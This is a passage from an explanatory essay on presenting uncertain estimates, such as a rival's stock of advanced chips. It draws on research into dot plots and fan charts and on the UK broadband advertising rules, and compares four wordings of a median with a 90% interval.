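Dot plots have the best supporting evidence of any chart here. Each dot represents an equal share of the probability, so readers can count dots instead of judging areas. With 20 dots for the chip stock, each dot stands for a 5% chance. Ten dots would be below 100,000, nine between 100,000 and 400,000, and one above 400,000. Only four would be above the interval's midpoint of 212,500, which makes it hard to mistake the midpoint for the median.

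Fernandes and colleagues (2018) tested such charts in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*. Participants repeatedly decided when to catch a bus and were paid according to how well they chose. Those who saw plots of 50 dots averaged 97% of the best possible result, five percentage points more than those who saw only a predicted arrival time. They also did better than people who read the uncertainty as text, whose results varied with the probability the text gave.

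This seems to contradict the temperature experiments, but people had to look up what the bracket meant, while they could count the dots. People also made many bus decisions and could learn from them. An official may see a chart of a rival's chips only once, so the advice to use a dot plot in a briefing is still an inference.

A fan chart shows how a forecast's uncertainty grows with time, usually as shaded bands that widen to the right. It suits an estimate of the chip stock over several years, but not on a single day. The closest test used the cone that American forecasters draw around a hurricane's expected path. *Non-expert interpretations of hurricane forecast uncertainty visualizations* (Ruginski et al., 2016) found that students who saw the cone tended to think the storm would grow, although the widening only meant that forecasters were less sure where it would go. Readers of a fan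 chart might similarly think the rival's stock is growing faster than it is.

The Bank of England published fan charts for decades. In 2024 Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting and recommended dropping them, partly because they added little useful information to the Bank's other publications and drew little public attention. This was his judgement after consulting people who used the forecasts, not the result of an experiment.

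### Replacing "up to" in broadband advertisements

British regulators have tried removing an upper figure. Until 2018, an internet provider could advertise "up to" a speed if at least 10% of its customers could get it. Research for the Advertising Standards Authority, published in 2016, found that many people expected to get a speed at or close to the advertised one, though most of them would not.

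Since 23 May 2018, providers have had to advertise a speed that at least half of customers can get between 8 and 10 in the evening, when networks are busiest. Providers call this speed "average", though it is a median. The change moved the advertised speed from roughly the 90th percentile to the middle of the distribution. The equivalent for the chip stock is to replace "up to 400,000" with "about 100,000".

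The consumer group Which? reported in August 2018 that eleven major suppliers had already cut the speeds they advertised. Basic packages that had offered "up to 17" megabits per second now offered an average of 10 or 11. Virgin Media's advertised speeds rose slightly because most of its customers were already getting more than the old figure.

Those results show that providers obeyed the rule, but not that customers now have more accurate expectations. Testing that would require comparing customers' expectations before and after the change with the speeds they got. Still, the rule addresses a weakness in the window advertisement, which disclosed the average but left "up to 47%" as the most prominent number, and many readers kept relying on that number.

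A median by itself can also mislead, because up to half of customers get less. Since March 2019, a code of practice from the telecoms regulator, Ofcom, has addressed this by requiring companies that signed it to give each customer a speed estimate for their own line and a guaranteed minimum speed before they buy. Customers therefore see a central figure and the bound that matters most to them, and they can leave without penalty if their speed stays below the minimum.

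An analyst can't copy that arrangement exactly for a rival's chips, because nobody can measure the rival's stock the way a provider can measure its customers' speeds. The analyst has to give a probability instead of a guarantee.

### The chip estimate in four versions

> The rival has up to 400,000 working advanced chips.

This can lead readers to take 400,000 as the estimate. Many shoppers read the maximum in the window advertisement that way, though it is an inference that officials would do the same. The sentence is also the easiest to distort when repeated, because dropping two words turns a limit into an estimate.

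> The rival has 25,000 to 400,000 working advanced chips.

The reader now has a lower bound but still has to guess the central figure. Many readers would probably choose the midpoint, 212,500, but that is an inference from experiments with symmetrical ranges. The experiment on unemployment figures directly supports the claim that omitting the central figure reduces trust.

> Our median estimate is that the rival has 100,000 working advanced chips. The 90% interval is 25,000 to 400,000.

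If readers repeat only one number here, it will most likely be 100,000, which is the right one to repeat. The unemployment experiments suggest that including the range will reduce trust little or not at all. Some readers won't know what a median or a 90% interval is, and may think that the true number can't exceed 400,000. "The true number is as likely to be above 100,000 as below it" would be clearer to them than "median", though longer.

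> Our median estimate is that the rival has 100,000 working advanced chips. The 90% interval is 25,000 to 400,000, and there is one chance in 20 that the rival has more than 400,000.

The last clause shows that 400,000 is neither the expected number nor an absolute limit. Experiments on probability words support putting the number in the sentence instead of in a separate table, but they did not test this sentence. One drawback is that the sentence ends with the largest figure, which a headline writer may pick out. Another is that it mentions only the upper tail, so a reader who wants to play down the threat may think the analyst is exaggerating. "One chance in 20" may also sound slightly more alarming than "5 in 100", because psychologists have found that people tend to judge a risk as larger when it is written as "1 in" some number.

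An analyst could reduce the first two problems by adding that there is also one chance in 20 that the rival has fewer than 25,000. If the analyst knows what the official has to decide, a threshold other than the end of the interval may be more useful. For a planner whose costs make the 80th percentile the best number to plan for, the most relevant sentence is "there is one chance in five that the rival has more than 203,000".
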